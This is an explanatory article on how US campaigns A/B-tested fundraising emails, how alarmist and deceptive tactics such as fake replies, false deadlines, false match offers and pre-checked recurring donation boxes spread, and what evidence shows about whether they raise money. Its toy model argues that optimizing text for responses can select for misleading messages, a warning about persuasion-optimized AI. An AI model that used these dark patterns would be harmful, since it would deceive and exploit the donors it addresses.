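# Political fundraising messages under A/B testing, and what they show about optimizing AI for persuasion

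## How campaigns test fundraising messages: the Obama emails of 2012

Candidates, party committees and other political groups send supporters emails and texts asking for money. For more than a decade, US campaigns have chosen the wording of these messages by testing it. Staff write several versions, send each to a random group of supporters, and send the one that raises the most money to everyone else. Marketers call this an A/B test and each version a variant. Over the same period, alarmist and misleading appeals became common. Campaigns can now have language models (AI systems that generate text) write the variants, and developers can train a model directly on people's responses. The older, human-run tests are therefore a useful guide to what automated testing may produce.

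Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign is the best-documented early case of testing fundraising messages. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that his staff would not discuss their emails before the vote. Afterwards, they gave talks and interviews about the emails and showed their test results.

Small-dollar fundraising means collecting modest gifts from many people, nearly always online. Donors tend to give repeatedly. In the 2014 election cycle, ActBlue, the main donation platform for Democrats, processed 6.9 million contributions under $250 from 1.4 million donors, about five each, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Begging for Dollars*. Email suits this kind of giving because it costs little and reaches a large list faster than any advertisement. Obama's 2012 campaign raised between $504 million and $690 million online, depending on the account, from some 4.5 million people, mostly through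 email.

Many of the appeals invoke a deadline, usually the end of a month or quarter. Viveca Novak of the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics, explained in WGBH's *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (2014) that campaigns care about these dates because they want healthy totals to show future donors and supporters. Candidates who look short of money also risk becoming targets. But the deadline only marks the end of an accounting period, and a gift that arrives the next morning still helps pay for the election.

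### The testing routine

Amelia Showalter ran the campaign's digital analytics and Toby Fallsgraff its email team, which had about 20 writers. Showalter (2013), in *What Drives Action Online?*, and Sutton (2013), in *Email Testing*, describe a routine that the staff repeated almost daily:

1. Writers produced a pile of drafts, and the team picked four to six of them.
2. The team wrote three subject lines for each draft, which made 12 to 18 variants. One subject line usually went on every draft, so that analysts could compare the drafts with each other.
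3. The campaign sent the variants to random samples that together made up about 20% of the list.
4. After about an hour, analysts counted the donations to each variant and projected what it would raise from the whole list. In its simplest form a projection is multiplication: dollars per recipient in the sample, times the number of recipients.
5. Everyone else received the winner. Staff often split this larger group again to test smaller things, such as the wording of the unsubscribe link.

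The two accounts differ on whether the team tested drafts and subject lines together. Sutton says the team chose the best draft first, then tested its subject lines. Showalter's slides show results for every combination of draft and subject line, so the team sent them all together, at least in the tests she presented.

Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails* puts the list at around 15 million people. A fifth of that is 3 million, or roughly 167,000 recipients for each of 18 variants. Bloomberg Businessweek wrote of tens of millions of subscribers, which would make the samples larger. But the samples did not represent the whole list. In Burstein and Showalter's *Email Optimization*, a webinar for marketers, Showalter said the campaign eventually stopped testing on people who had never donated, because they answered too slowly. For early-morning tests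 it sometimes left out the West Coast, where supporters were still asleep. The winning email was therefore chosen mostly on the responses of past donors who gave within the hour.

On 17 October 2012, three weeks before the election, the campaign sent messages to 166 segments of its list, and 84 of those sends were A/B tests, according to MediaPost's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual Testing*. Showalter roughly estimated that testing brought in an extra $200 million over the campaign. She told Burstein that the staff were too busy running tests to keep the records needed for a precise figure.

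### The test of 26 June 2012

In one famous test, the winning email had the subject line "I will be outspent". Press accounts of the test disagree on nearly every number. Franz, in *President Obama's victories in … email campaigning?*, counts 12 subject lines, with the best projected to raise $2,540,866 and the worst $403,603. Leddy (2013), in *Crunching data in the campaign cave*, also mentions a dozen, but compares the winner with a loser projected to raise $545,000. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the winner beat 17 other variants.

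A table that the campaign's digital director, Teddy Goff, put in his slides settles the matter. Goff, in *What We Learned*, lists six drafts with three subject lines each and gives each version's result as a percentage of the winner's:

| Draft | With "Last chance: Join Michelle and me" | With its second subject line | With its third subject line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | "Thankful every day": 21.5% | "Last call: Join Michelle and me": 35.2% |
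| 2 | 21.3% | "Michelle time": 23.8% | "Deadline: Join Michelle and me": 23.8% |
| 3 | 40.7% | "The one thing the polls got right…": 15.9% | "The most popular Obama": 26.0% |
| 4 | 33.4% | "Do this for Michelle": 28.1% | "Would love to meet you": 29.7% |
| 5 | 30.9% | "If you believe in what we're doing…": 35.9% | "Change": 28.0% |
| 6 | 58.9% | "Some scary numbers": 76.4% | "I will be outspent": 100% |

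The 18 variants had only 13 different subject lines, 12 besides the winner's, because all six drafts shared one. "The one thing the polls got right…" had the lowest projection, $403,603, which was 15.9% of the winner's. "Thankful every day", the third-weakest version, was projected to raise $545,000.

The best and worst versions in the table differed in both subject line and email draft, so the $2.1 million difference can't be credited to a few words in a subject line alone, as it usually is. With the same subject line, changing the draft raised the result from 21% of the winner's total to 59%. Changing the subject line on draft 6 then raised it from 59% to 100%. The draft seems to have mattered at least as much as the subject line.

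The full text of draft 6, which was about money, is in ProPublica's *I will be outspent* (2012), part of its collection of that year's campaign emails. Obama wrote that if things continued as they had so far, he would be the first president in modern history to be outspent by his opponent in a re-election campaign. He added that he could survive being outspent, but not 10 to 1. Michelangelo D'Agostino, the analyst who built the forecasting model, told a Harvard audience about the test, and Leddy observed that the two strongest subject lines played on supporters' anxieties. The comparison within draft 6 supports this observation, since a neutral subject line on the same email did clearly worse than either, though this was only one test on one day.

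When the campaign sent the winning message to the full list, it raised $2.6 million, slightly more than projected. This is a good sign for the method, because the top result among many noisy measurements usually owes something to luck and tends to do worse when repeated. However, the staff chose which test to make public, and they would naturally have picked a success.

### What won, and how quickly it faded

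The staff bet on the test results, but Showalter told Bloomberg Businessweek that they were "so bad at predicting what would win" that it strengthened the case for testing. When attempts to make the emails prettier failed, the team tried making them uglier, with oversized links, plain text instead of buttons, and yellow highlighting. These changes often won, as did mild swearing and subject lines that could have come from a friend. Fallsgraff said the campaign's best subject line was probably "Hey."

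An email with a casual subject line could still be urgent. In one headed "Hey", which ProPublica preserved as *Hey*, the campaign's chief operating officer told supporters that Romney and the Republicans had raised more in May and asked them to donate before midnight.

Most of these findings are recollections, and the one detailed set of figures for "Hey" shows a more mixed record than the subject line's reputation suggests. Showalter's slides from another test give donors and dollars for 18 variants, including a "Hey" version of each of six drafts. "Hey" raised the most money for two of the drafts. The overall winner used the recipient's first name as its subject line, and Showalter recalled this as the only time "Hey" lost. The figures also show how much luck can affect a test. The variant headed "You decide" had the fewest donors, 222, yet came third in money with $27,185, so a few people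 must have given large sums.

No technique kept winning tests indefinitely. The team worried that yellow highlighting worked only because it was new, so it ran a controlled experiment with eight groups of supporters and three consecutive emails. Showalter reported that novelty was a factor. The experiment is firmer evidence than the staff's general remark that every trick eventually stopped working, because the groups differed only in which emails carried the highlighting.

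The outspending appeal also faded. The campaign returned to it in ProPublica's *How we handle being outspent* (2012), dated 30 June, and *What it means to be outspent* (2012), dated 13 July. Showalter told Burstein that it was very effective for most of the summer and then stopped working. Supporters may have tired of it, but the facts had also changed. On 10 September, Obama announced in ProPublica's *Good news* (2012) that his side had raised more than the Republicans for the first time since April. Nobody ran an experiment that could separate the two explanations.

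### What an hour of donations leaves out

A proxy metric is an easily measured stand-in for the real goal. The usual proxies in email marketing are opens and clicks. Showalter's team looked at both but based its decisions on donations alone, because donations were the purpose of the email. This was sensible because it protected the campaign from subject lines that made people open an email and then annoyed them.

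Donations in the first hour are still a proxy for what a campaign wants, which is money over its whole life, along with votes and volunteers. A party also wants supporters who will be there at the next election. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once people start choosing their actions to raise it. An email can raise more in its first hour because it makes a better case or because it frightens or misinforms people, and the campaign can't tell which from the total alone.

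The testing routine's most obvious omission was a check for accuracy. PolitiFact's *Will Barack Obama be outraised by Mitt Romney?* examined the prediction that Obama would be outspent and found evidence on both sides, so the claim was defensible, if slanted. But the routine would have treated the claim the same way had it been false.

The tests did not measure regret either. Econsultancy describes one on the page where donors could store their card details. The original text invited them to save the details to make the process quicker next time. When the text was changed to "Now save your payment information", around 20% to 30% more people did so. The explanation given was that saving now felt like the next step rather than an optional extra. This is a mild example of what designers call a dark pattern, an interface that leads people into choices they did not intend, and the team found it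 simply by following the test results. A donor who misread the page counted as a success, just like one who wanted the convenience. Staff did take some care with the one-click donation links that the stored details made possible, adding a line to warn that the gift would go through immediately.

The campaign also studied later giving, which its daily routine did not require. In its More Email Experiment, a randomly chosen group received extra fundraising emails over a longer period. These people gave more, and modestly more of them unsubscribed. Showalter credits the resulting decision to send more email with $20 million to $30 million. Bloomberg Businessweek concluded that most people will not unsubscribe however much a campaign sends, which goes further than her account. She said unsubscribes mattered less to her than they would to other organizations because a campaign is "a finite venture".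 The experiment did not measure what supporters thought of the emails in 2013, after the campaign had ended.

Fallsgraff defended the approach on democratic grounds. "We let our supporters design the program we were running," he told MediaPost's conference, and he saw the continued donations as an answer to complaints. His argument has some merit, since supporters could leave the list and most of them stayed. But only the people who donated quickly shaped the emails, so someone who found a message dishonest and closed it had no influence on the next draft.

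### A toy example: how testing more variants can select for misleading ones

No one in this story has to intend to deceive. Suppose that each variant has a one-in-ten chance of being misleading, by accident or otherwise. Suppose too that misleading variants raise somewhat more money on average. Honest variants get scores from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and misleading ones from N(1,1), the same curve moved up by one. The campaign sends whichever variant scores highest. How often is the winner misleading? (These numbers are invented for illustration, not estimates from any campaign.)

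With one variant there is no choice to make, and the answer is 10%. With two variants, there is an 18% chance that exactly one is misleading, and in that case it beats the honest one 76% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that both are misleading. The total is 0.18 × 0.76 + 0.01, or about 15%. For *n* variants the general formula is

P(*n*) = 0.1 *n* ∫ φ(*x* − 1) [0.9 Φ(*x*) + 0.1 Φ(*x* − 1)]^(*n* − 1) d*x*

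where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw from it falls below *x*. Working it out numerically gives the second column below.

| Variants tested | Exact test | Noisy test | Misleading variants have no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| 18 | 35% | 21% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 34% | 10% |

The share rises because winners come from the high end of the curve, where misleading variants are over-represented. A given misleading variant is about 4.5 times as likely as a given honest one to score 2, which is typical for the best of 18, and about 20 times as likely to score 3.5, which is close to the typical best of 1,000. Testing more variants can therefore make the messages a campaign sends less honest, even if its writers are as honest as before.

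Noise weakens the effect. The third column assumes that luck accounts for three quarters of the variance in measured scores. The advantage of misleading variants then shrinks from one standard deviation of the scores to half of one, and 18 variants yield a misleading winner 21% of the time instead of 35%. Real tests contain plenty of luck, as the "You decide" result shows. An organization that improves its measurements, with bigger samples or longer waits, gets better at finding the variants that raise money, including misleading ones if those do.

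In the last column, misleading variants have no advantage, so even a test of 1,000 variants picks a misleading one only as often as the writers produce one. If honest variants raised more money, testing would favor them. Testing favors misleading variants only if they raise more money, and the 2012 figures cannot establish that they do, because nobody scored the Obama variants for accuracy.

The example covers a single round, but writers learn from winners. If they imitated the first round's winners so closely that 35% of the next drafts were misleading, an exact test of 18 variants would pick a misleading one 76% of the time. Software can also imitate winners, as when Meta trained an advertising model on clicks.

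### The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, 2013 and 2014

The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's arm for winning seats in the House of Representatives, was the most visible user of tested email in the next election cycle. In The Washington Post's *From shaming to semi-stalking, Democrats flood inboxes for last-minute campaign cash* (2014), the committee's digital director, Brandon English, explained how it picked its appeals: "Lots and lots and lots and lots and lots of testing." He and a team of 12 wrote and sent most emails within an hour, usually in reaction to the news. A run of messages in July 2014 about Obama's possible impeachment helped raise $2.1 million, then a record for the committee. The average online gift was $18.

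The tone was much darker than "Hey". Salon's *Kiss any hope goodbye, Dems* (2014) collected 17 subject lines from a single month, including "doomed", "absolute meltdown", "all hope is lost" and, three times, "CRUSHING blow". The emails themselves were often tamer. The one headed "throw in the towel" told readers to do so only if Republicans massively outraised the party by the quarterly deadline. In May 2014, Time's *Democrats Induce Panic to Raise Money Before 2014 Election* pointed out that the committee had more money than its Republican counterpart, and that few people expected Democrats to retake the House however much it raised.

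It is harder to say how much of this came from the Obama campaign. Years later, an unnamed operative told BuzzFeed News, in *This Is B-A-D*, that the committee had created its model "back in 2013", but dated emails complicate that recollection. In October 2012 the committee was already asking supporters to close a spending gap that same day, as ProPublica (2012) recorded. Two months earlier, Bangor Daily News' *Fundraising email* (2012) had reported that Obama and other Democrats were sending dire warnings increasingly often. English had led the committee's email since 2006, according to Mummalaneni, Wang and Isaac (2024), in *Email Campaigns That Suit the Candidate*, so the committee did not need Obama's staff to teach it email fundraising. It seems most likely that alarm and testing were both in use before 2013 and that the committee then used them more heavily. Some of its former digital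 staff took that experience to a consulting firm, Mothership Strategies, in 2014, as data4democracy recounts in *The Mothership Vortex*.

The program succeeded by its own measure. HuffPost (2015) reported that the committee raised over $70 million online in 2014, nearly all of it by email. But there is no public table like Goff's showing calm and alarming variants side by side for the committee. Outsiders know what it sent, what it raised in total, and that its staff said they tested. The lists of subject lines also need some care. A supporter who compiled one for Daily Kos' *Re* acknowledged that a few might have been test versions that never reached the full mailing list, though he thought the volume of emails made that unlikely.

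The argument over the program was largely about what the tests could measure. Zac Moffatt, who had run Mitt Romney's digital campaign, took the committee's side. He assumed that its staff compared unsubscribes with revenue every day and knew better than any reporter whether they were emailing people too often. A spokesman added data showing that most people on the list were habitual voters, as evidence that gloomy emails did not keep them from voting. That evidence is weak because habitual voters would mostly turn out anyway. A comparison with similar voters who got fewer emails would have been more informative. One progressive activist told HuffPost that no one knew whether a more engaging series of emails would have raised even more money. Hourly tests of email variants cannot settle that question, because all the variants go to people who have already received months of similar emails.

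The emails may also have hurt other groups' fundraising. HuffPost cited industry figures for nonprofits in 2014, in which response rates fell by 11% for fundraising emails and 25% for advocacy emails, while online revenue rose by 14%. Each group gained by sending more, even as the average email did worse. These figures cover nonprofits in general and do not show that alarm caused the decline, but they are consistent with supporters' attention being a shared resource that every group has a reason to overuse. When a supporter stops reading political email, every Democratic campaign loses a reader, but the committee's test results include only its own donations.

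Fading novelty also pushes campaigns toward more extreme messages. If an appeal weakens as people get used to it, the next winning message has to stand out from the last, and the quickest way to stand out from a warning is to write a more alarming one. In 2014 a consultant named Lewis told Good Morning America that, based on his firm's data and testing, extreme subject lines had already lost some of their impact because everyone was using them. That left campaigns to become more extreme or try something else. Escalation is easier for a writer with an hour to produce an email, who can always add more capital letters, but there are alternatives. The Obama team rationed its yellow highlighting once the effect began to fade, according to Econsultancy, and Rospars (2014), in *Obama Digital Guru Joe Rospars to Democrats*, told the party to be more creative.

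The committee eventually tried emails that promised not to ask for money. The Center for Public Integrity counted more than two dozen of them since January 2017 in *Are congressional Democrats lying their way to riches?* In one, from the House Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi, a link led to a survey that ended with a request for $3. A fundraising consultant thought the committee was doing what worked. Leo McDevitt, a copywriter in California, told the Center that he no longer gave to the committee because its solicitations put him off. In an A/B test, he would count the same as any other recipient who did not donate that day.

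## How common manipulative emails became: the Princeton study of 2020

Lists of subject lines, like the one Salon printed in 2014, show how alarming fundraising emails could get, but not how common the alarming ones were, because people save outrageous emails and delete dull ones. Measuring their frequency requires collecting every email that a large number of campaigns send.

*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a Princeton University study, analyzed more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 senders during the 2020 election. The senders included candidates for federal and state office and political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections. The study counts a tactic as manipulative if it uses some level of deception or clickbait, and it concluded that such tactics were "the norm, not the exception".

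### Six ways to get an email opened

The team wrote a program that signed up for mailing lists and set up a server to store the emails. According to The Cyber Post, the first 100,000 emails arrived between 2 December 2019 and 25 June 2020, and the researchers described their collection as about a hundred times larger than any that academics had previously analyzed.

The code that Mathur and colleagues released searches for the tactics in the sender's name and the subject line, which are most of what people see before deciding whether to open an email. People open only about a fifth of political emails, according to Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design. Three of the six tactics are dark patterns, which deceive people through the way an inbox displays messages. The other three are clickbait, which teases or presses people into opening an email. The examples here are illustrations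 and do not come from the Princeton collection.

| Tactic | Type | What the sender does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake conversation | Dark pattern | Formats the sender's name to look like an exchange already under way | From: "Dana, me (2)" |
| Obscured name | Dark pattern | Hides who is writing | From: "Account Notice" |
| Fake reply or forward | Dark pattern | Starts the subject line with "Re:" or "Fwd:" when there was no earlier message | "Re: your answer" |
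| Forward referencing | Clickbait | Withholds something that the reader must open the email to learn | "You won't believe who just called" |
| Sensationalism | Clickbait | Uses shocking or exaggerated language | "CRUSHING blow" |
| Urgency | Clickbait | Presses the reader to act at once | "FINAL ATTEMPT" |

The dark patterns are easier to count reliably than clickbait, which requires more judgment. A subject line either contains "Re:" or doesn't, and a program that has never written to a campaign cannot be receiving a genuine reply. Obama's "I will be outspent" is somewhat alarming and leaves the reader wondering by how much, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it belongs in the table. Any figure for clickbait depends on what the researchers chose to count.

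### What the team found

The median active sender used dark patterns in 5% of its emails and clickbait in 37%. A supporter who received one email a day from a sender with these rates would get about 18 a year with a deceptive sender name or subject line, and 135 with clickbait. Deceptive Patterns reports that senders in both parties and at all levels of office used these tactics.

Whether this makes manipulation "the norm" depends on the tactic. The typical sender used clickbait routinely. Deception through the inbox display was much rarer, at one email in twenty, and the paper says that clickbait is not directly deceptive. A subject line that says "final hours" may be true. The paper criticizes clickbait because it exploits curiosity and pressure, and because it can lead people to open emails that contain false claims.

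News coverage from 2020 drew on an earlier working paper, in which Mathur and colleagues analyzed only the first 100,000 emails. In that sample, the median sender used at least one of the six tactics in 43% of their emails, yet a majority of all emails contained at least one. The two figures can differ if the senders who email most also use the tactics most, or if a minority of senders use them in almost every email.

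None of these figures covers the body of the email, where the researchers also found misleading match offers, which promise that someone else will add to each donation. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that 13,000 of the first 100,000 emails mentioned a match, and that in October 2020 Donald Trump's campaign promised one of 825%. Contribution limits make such offers hard to believe. At the time, one person could give a candidate $2,800 per election, so a single backer matching at 825% would reach the limit after other people had given $339. Slow Boring's *🚨 🚨 Trump is TERRIFIED of your grassroots support* puts the share of emails with match claims at 11% and calls the claims fraudulent. But a group can in principle arrange a real match, so some of the offers counted may be real. The figures also leave out the donation page, where some campaigns used pre-checked boxes to turn a single gift into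 a recurring one.

The Princeton team collected emails from different locations in the US and found that senders were refining their manipulative tactics with A/B tests. An outsider can detect such a test because subscribers to the same list receive different versions of an email. But outsiders can't see the donations each version brought in, so they can't tell whether the manipulative version raised more.

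Second, some senders shared email addresses with other groups, violating their own privacy policies. This weakens Toby Fallsgraff's argument that supporters shaped the Obama program by choosing to stay. Someone who unsubscribes from one campaign may still get emails from groups it shared the address with, and those groups have no earlier relationship with that person to protect.

The study covers a single election, so it cannot show that manipulation had increased since 2012. The team also had no donation records for the emails, so it could measure how often senders used a tactic but not how much money it raised.

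### Does manipulation raise more money?

In the toy example, testing favored misleading emails only if they raised more than honest ones. The usual reason to think they do is that campaigns need money and would stop using a strategy that didn't raise it. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor who studies digital campaigning, made this argument to Slow Boring.

The argument has some force, since campaigns can see their donations and outsiders can't. But it assumes that campaigns know which emails work best, and the study by Mummalaneni and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. They analyzed 764 emails that 19 Democratic presidential candidates sent between 25 May and 26 June 2019, and matched them to daily donations in each state. Software scored the body of each email on 42 categories of words, and a statistical method condensed these into 14 traits. The authors then estimated how donations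 changed when a candidate's emails over the past three days leaned more heavily on a trait. In simplified form, their model is

log(donations + 1) = usual level for this candidate in this state + effect of the day + effect of the number of emails + Σ (effect of trait *k* for this candidate × score on trait *k*) + error

The first term accounts for candidates who are always popular in certain states. The second removes the effects of news and holidays that changed donations for everyone. This leaves the link between changes in a candidate's wording and changes in the donations that candidate receives.

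No trait helped all four leading candidates, and none hurt all four. The traits closest to the tone of an alarmist or pleading email had these effects, where a plus sign marks a statistically significant rise in donations and a minus sign a significant fall:

| Trait | Biden | Buttigieg | Sanders | Warren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | + | − | − | |
| Risk | | | − | |
| Mortality | | + | + | − |
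| Vulnerability | − | + | | + |
| Solicitation | + | | − | + |

The name "empathy" is a little misleading, since words for negative emotions contribute heavily to that trait. Even so, it helped only one of the four. The authors estimate that small changes in wording would have raised donations by 9% on average, and they found that candidates were not already using the traits that worked best for them. This casts some doubt on the view that years of testing had taught campaigns what works. The authors note that campaigns mostly test small things such as subject lines, suggested amounts and the placement of links. That would leave the body of the email less refined, which may explain the finding.

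These results are tentative because the model estimates as many as 14 separate effects from only 33 days of variation in each candidate's wording. Letting each candidate's usual level change from week to week made more of the results statistically insignificant. The study also leaves out subject lines, where most of the Princeton tactics appear, and its data stop four days before the end of the quarter, when campaigns rely most on deadlines.

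An experiment can avoid some of these problems by deciding at random who receives which email. Lawall, Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Negative political identities and costly political action*, ran one with a British party during the 2019 general election, on the condition that they did not name it. They divided 89,941 of the party's supporters into five groups of about 18,000. One group received no email. The others received a request for money that urged them to do one of four things:

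- help their own party win
- defeat the rival party
- win as Remainers, people who wanted Britain to stay in the European Union
- stop Brexit, Britain's departure from it

Only the "stop Brexit" email did detectably better than no email. A week later, 398 people in that group had donated, compared with 352 in the group that received nothing. The reported increase in the chance of donating is around 15%, although the raw counts give 13%. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is a loose standard. With four emails to compare, chance alone could produce at least one difference that large up to a third of the time.

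The comparison between the two Brexit emails is stronger. "Stop Brexit" produced 0.5 percentage points more donors than the Remainer version, on a base of about 2%. Part of that gap arose because the Remainer email did slightly worse than sending nothing, probably by chance. Attacking the rival party worked no better than praising the supporters' own party.

The group sent the angry "stop Brexit" email gave only 2% more in total than the group sent no email, a difference that could easily be chance. People who had donated before did not respond to the negative message, and the extra donors were supporters who had never given. A party that wants more small donors might still choose the email, but it would have little reason to expect more money. The email was also honest about its purpose, so the experiment tests hostility and not deception.

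The question is hard to settle because the effect is small. An experiment needs about 37,000 people per email, twice as many as the British party had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.3% at the usual 5% significance level. Even the Obama campaign's tests could miss such a difference. "You decide" drew 222 donors in 2012, and 15% of that is 33 people, about one and a half times the gap that chance typically produces between two groups of that size. Daily tests may still favor the slightly stronger appeal in the long run, but the staff could easily draw the wrong lesson from any one of them.

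*The nature and impact of emotional content in congressional candidate emails* reports that emails from candidates for the US House contained more anger and enthusiasm than letters to newspapers about politics. The authors also ran a quasi-experiment with real campaign emails during the 2018 election and found little evidence that this emotional content influenced citizens. However, they studied voters' behavior, and donors may respond differently.

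The evidence on urgency is thin. Gabrielle Goldstein, research director at the Sister District Action Network, which works on Democratic state legislative campaigns, reported a small pilot. Emails with a specific fundraising goal, request and deadline raised more money from more people than general appeals did. The pilot changed all three together, so the effect of the deadline alone is unknown. A specific deadline can also be real, and then it is useful information.

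There is better evidence that matching offers work when the match is genuine. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, summarizes an experiment by the economists Dean Karlan and John List. Offering a match raised 55% more money per appeal in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, but had little effect in other states. Adding $2 or $3 to each dollar worked no better than adding $1. A false offer might work equally well on people who believe it, at least until they find out, but this result is no reason to promise an 825% match.

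Klar and Piston studied appeals from several organizations competing for the same people's donations. They found that the competing appeals did not increase total giving, and that a good appeal mainly changed which organization received the money.

The political scientist Adam Bonica argues that Democrats as a whole are getting less from their fundraising. Writing for data4democracy, he estimates that fundraising costs consumed 8 cents of each campaign dollar in 2008 and more than 50 cents by 2024. That fits the idea that aggressive messages wear donors out, but so many groups were competing for the same donors by 2024 that costs might have risen even without such messages.

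These studies offer some evidence that negative messages and real matching offers work, and very little that alarm alone does. None of them tested a false claim, which would have required researchers to deceive donors. A campaign that sends a false deadline as one of 18 variants has already run that test, but it has no reason to publish the result.

### Emails and texts since 2020

Later studies have mostly measured things other than manipulation. Virginia Tech's *Researchers investigate how political campaigns use and abuse email addresses* (2025) describes a project that signed fake identities up for presidential candidates' mailing lists. The emails they received during the 2024 primaries focused more on donors than on issues. Augusta Free Press adds that identities that donated received about two and a half times as many emails as those that did not, and more requests for further donations.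 The Princeton team's automated subscribers presumably gave nothing, so its collection may understate what a regular donor receives. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) draws on 2,076 campaign emails to look for text written by AI.

Text messages are now a large part of fundraising, but the evidence on them is more anecdotal. Cheek (2025), in *JPM-CORPUS-we-ve-asked-six-times.xlsx*, published all 580 texts that one person received from Democratic-aligned groups between mid-December 2023 and mid-November 2024, more than 50 a month. Other people may have received quite different messages. WBUR (2024) reported that the effect of so many texts was not yet clear, and that Kamala Harris's campaign had complained of a surge in activity from "so-called Scam PACs", which claimed to support her and flooded voters with messages.

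The evidence from the 2026 midterms is mixed. In July, MPR News' *‘Action required,’ ‘Leadership chose, YOU’* (2026) quoted subject lines such as "Please read before deleting" and "Trump said WHAT?!", and said some of the emails resembled phishing, the fraudulent messages that criminals use to steal passwords. But Campaigns & Elections' *Democrats Reckon With Digital Fundraising Tactics Ahead of 2026* reported that many Democratic candidates and committees were avoiding dubious matching offers and fake deadlines, and criticizing groups that still used them. ActBlue now forbids matching offers that it cannot verify.

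## The pre-checked donation box and the rules that followed

Fundraising emails lead to a donation page, which campaigns can also design to raise more money. In 2012, Obama's team found that more people saved their card details when the page presented saving as the normal next step. The pre-checked box, a common device, works in a similar way. An option such as "Make this a monthly recurring donation" is on unless the donor turns it off, so someone who means to give $50 once and overlooks the box is charged every month.

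The pre-checked box is easier to study than a misleading email because outsiders can count refunds, even though they can't see who misread a donation page. Donation platforms must report every contribution to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that administers federal campaign finance law, and the reports include refunds.

### What the Trump campaign changed in 2020

Donald Trump's re-election campaign took online donations through WinRed, a for-profit company created in 2019 to compete with ActBlue. Shane Goldmacher of The New York Times used interviews, federal records and archived copies of the site to trace how the campaign's donation page changed. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran his investigation, under the title *How Trump steered supporters into unwitting donations*.

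| 2020 | Change to the donation page | What someone who meant to give $100 once could pay |
|---|---|---|
| March | A small yellow box, already checked, made the donation monthly | $100, then $100 every month |
| June | A second pre-checked box, known inside the campaign as the "money bomb", added another donation of the same size | $200, then $100 every month |
| September | The yellow box made the donation weekly instead of monthly | Up to $600 within 30 days |
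| October | As many as nine lines of bold text, partly in capitals, came before the mention of weekly charges | Up to $600 within 30 days, with less warning |

The money bomb began as an experiment, with an early test in the run-up to Trump's birthday on 14 June. That Sunday became the campaign's biggest day for online donations up to then. The party's chair told Fox News that Republicans were "thinking smarter digitally" and did not mention the box. One record day is weak evidence that the box increased donations, since a birthday appeal would probably have raised extra money anyway, but a team watching daily totals acts on results like that.

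The campaign switched to weekly charges just after learning that Biden had outraised it by more than $150 million in August. Soon afterwards it took the mention of weekly charges out of bold type and moved it below other text that was in bold. Bruce Turner of Arizona said that his wife gave $1,000 in early October, that the campaign had taken $6,000 by election day, and that it returned $5,000 the following week.

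Senior Trump officials told Goldmacher they did not know who came up with the weekly boxes. They said nearly all online fundraising decisions came from the campaign's digital director, Gary Coby, and WinRed's president, Gerrit Lansing. WinRed replied that campaigns decide how to use its tools.

The weekly withdrawals continued until 14 December, almost six weeks after the election. By then two Republican senators facing runoffs in Georgia, David Perdue and Kelly Loeffler, had put weekly boxes on their own pages. Their campaigns refunded $4.8 million between 24 November and the end of the year, more than three times as much as their Democratic opponents, who had raised far more online.

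In April 2021 the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the party's committee for House races, warned donors beside the pre-checked box that if they unchecked it, "we will have to tell Trump you're a DEFECTOR". A second pre-checked box committed them to another donation on 15 April, according to KTVZ's *GOP group tells online donors*.

### The refunds and the campaign's defense

In the last two and a half months of 2020, Trump's campaign, the national party and their shared accounts issued over 530,000 refunds to online donors, worth $64.3 million, by Goldmacher's count. Biden's campaign and the equivalent Democratic committees issued 37,000, worth $5.6 million. Over the whole year, the Trump operation returned 10.7% of what it had raised through WinRed, or more than $122 million. Biden's operation returned 2.2% of its ActBlue donations, about $21 million, according to the Washington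 Examiner's *FEC wants prechecked 'recurring donations' banned after Trump use*.

The timing suggests that the later changes raised refunds more than the first one did. From the start of the year through Trump's birthday, the refund rate was 2.18% for Trump and 2.17% for Biden. From the next day until the end of December, Biden's rate was 2.24% and Trump's was 12.29%. The monthly box had been on the page since about March without raising refunds much, and the increase followed the money bomb and then the weekly charges. However, some monthly donors may have taken a while to notice the monthly charges.

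Campaigns must return money above the $2,800 legal limit, so some refunds don't reflect a donor's regret. A pianist in New York gave more than 100 times and got back $87,716.50. After election day, Trump's campaign issued more than $7 million in refunds of over $5,000 each, while Biden's issued roughly $47,000 in refunds of that size. Regret and the legal limit can both lead to the same refund, because automatic repeat donations can push donors past the limit without their noticing.

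The campaign benefited even from donations it later refunded. They arrived in September and October, when it was short of cash, and Trump could use money raised after the election to help repay them. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article compares this to an interest-free loan. WinRed charged 30 cents plus 3.8% on each donation and kept these fees when donations were refunded, which brought it roughly $5 million, before expenses, from the Trump refunds alone. ActBlue said it did not keep fees on refunded donations.

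Jason Miller, a spokesman for Trump, answered that donors had formally disputed only 0.87% of the campaign's WinRed transactions with their card companies. That is about 200,000 transactions, worth $19.7 million. The figure excludes most people who wanted their money back, because WinRed usually granted refunds to avoid formal disputes, which cost it more than refunds did. Trump officials attributed the surge in complaints after the election to his defeat.

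WinRed said that it emailed every donor at least once before a repeat charge and made refunds "exceptionally easy". The emails helped some people. Keith Millhouse, a consultant in California who had meant to give to Perdue once, canceled his recurring donation when the reminder came. But by then WinRed had processed an additional $100 "bonus" contribution, and he decided getting it back was not worth the trouble.

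Lansing also pointed out that Democrats had used recurring donation programs. A screenshot published by the digital rights group EFF shows that in August 2020 the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee's donation form had "Yes, count me in!" already selected under the heading "Make it monthly!" The committee defended the form, saying it used clear language and confirmed donors' choices. According to Truthout, the confirmation was a pop-up that told donors what they had signed up for, and the Republican committee's page didn't have one.

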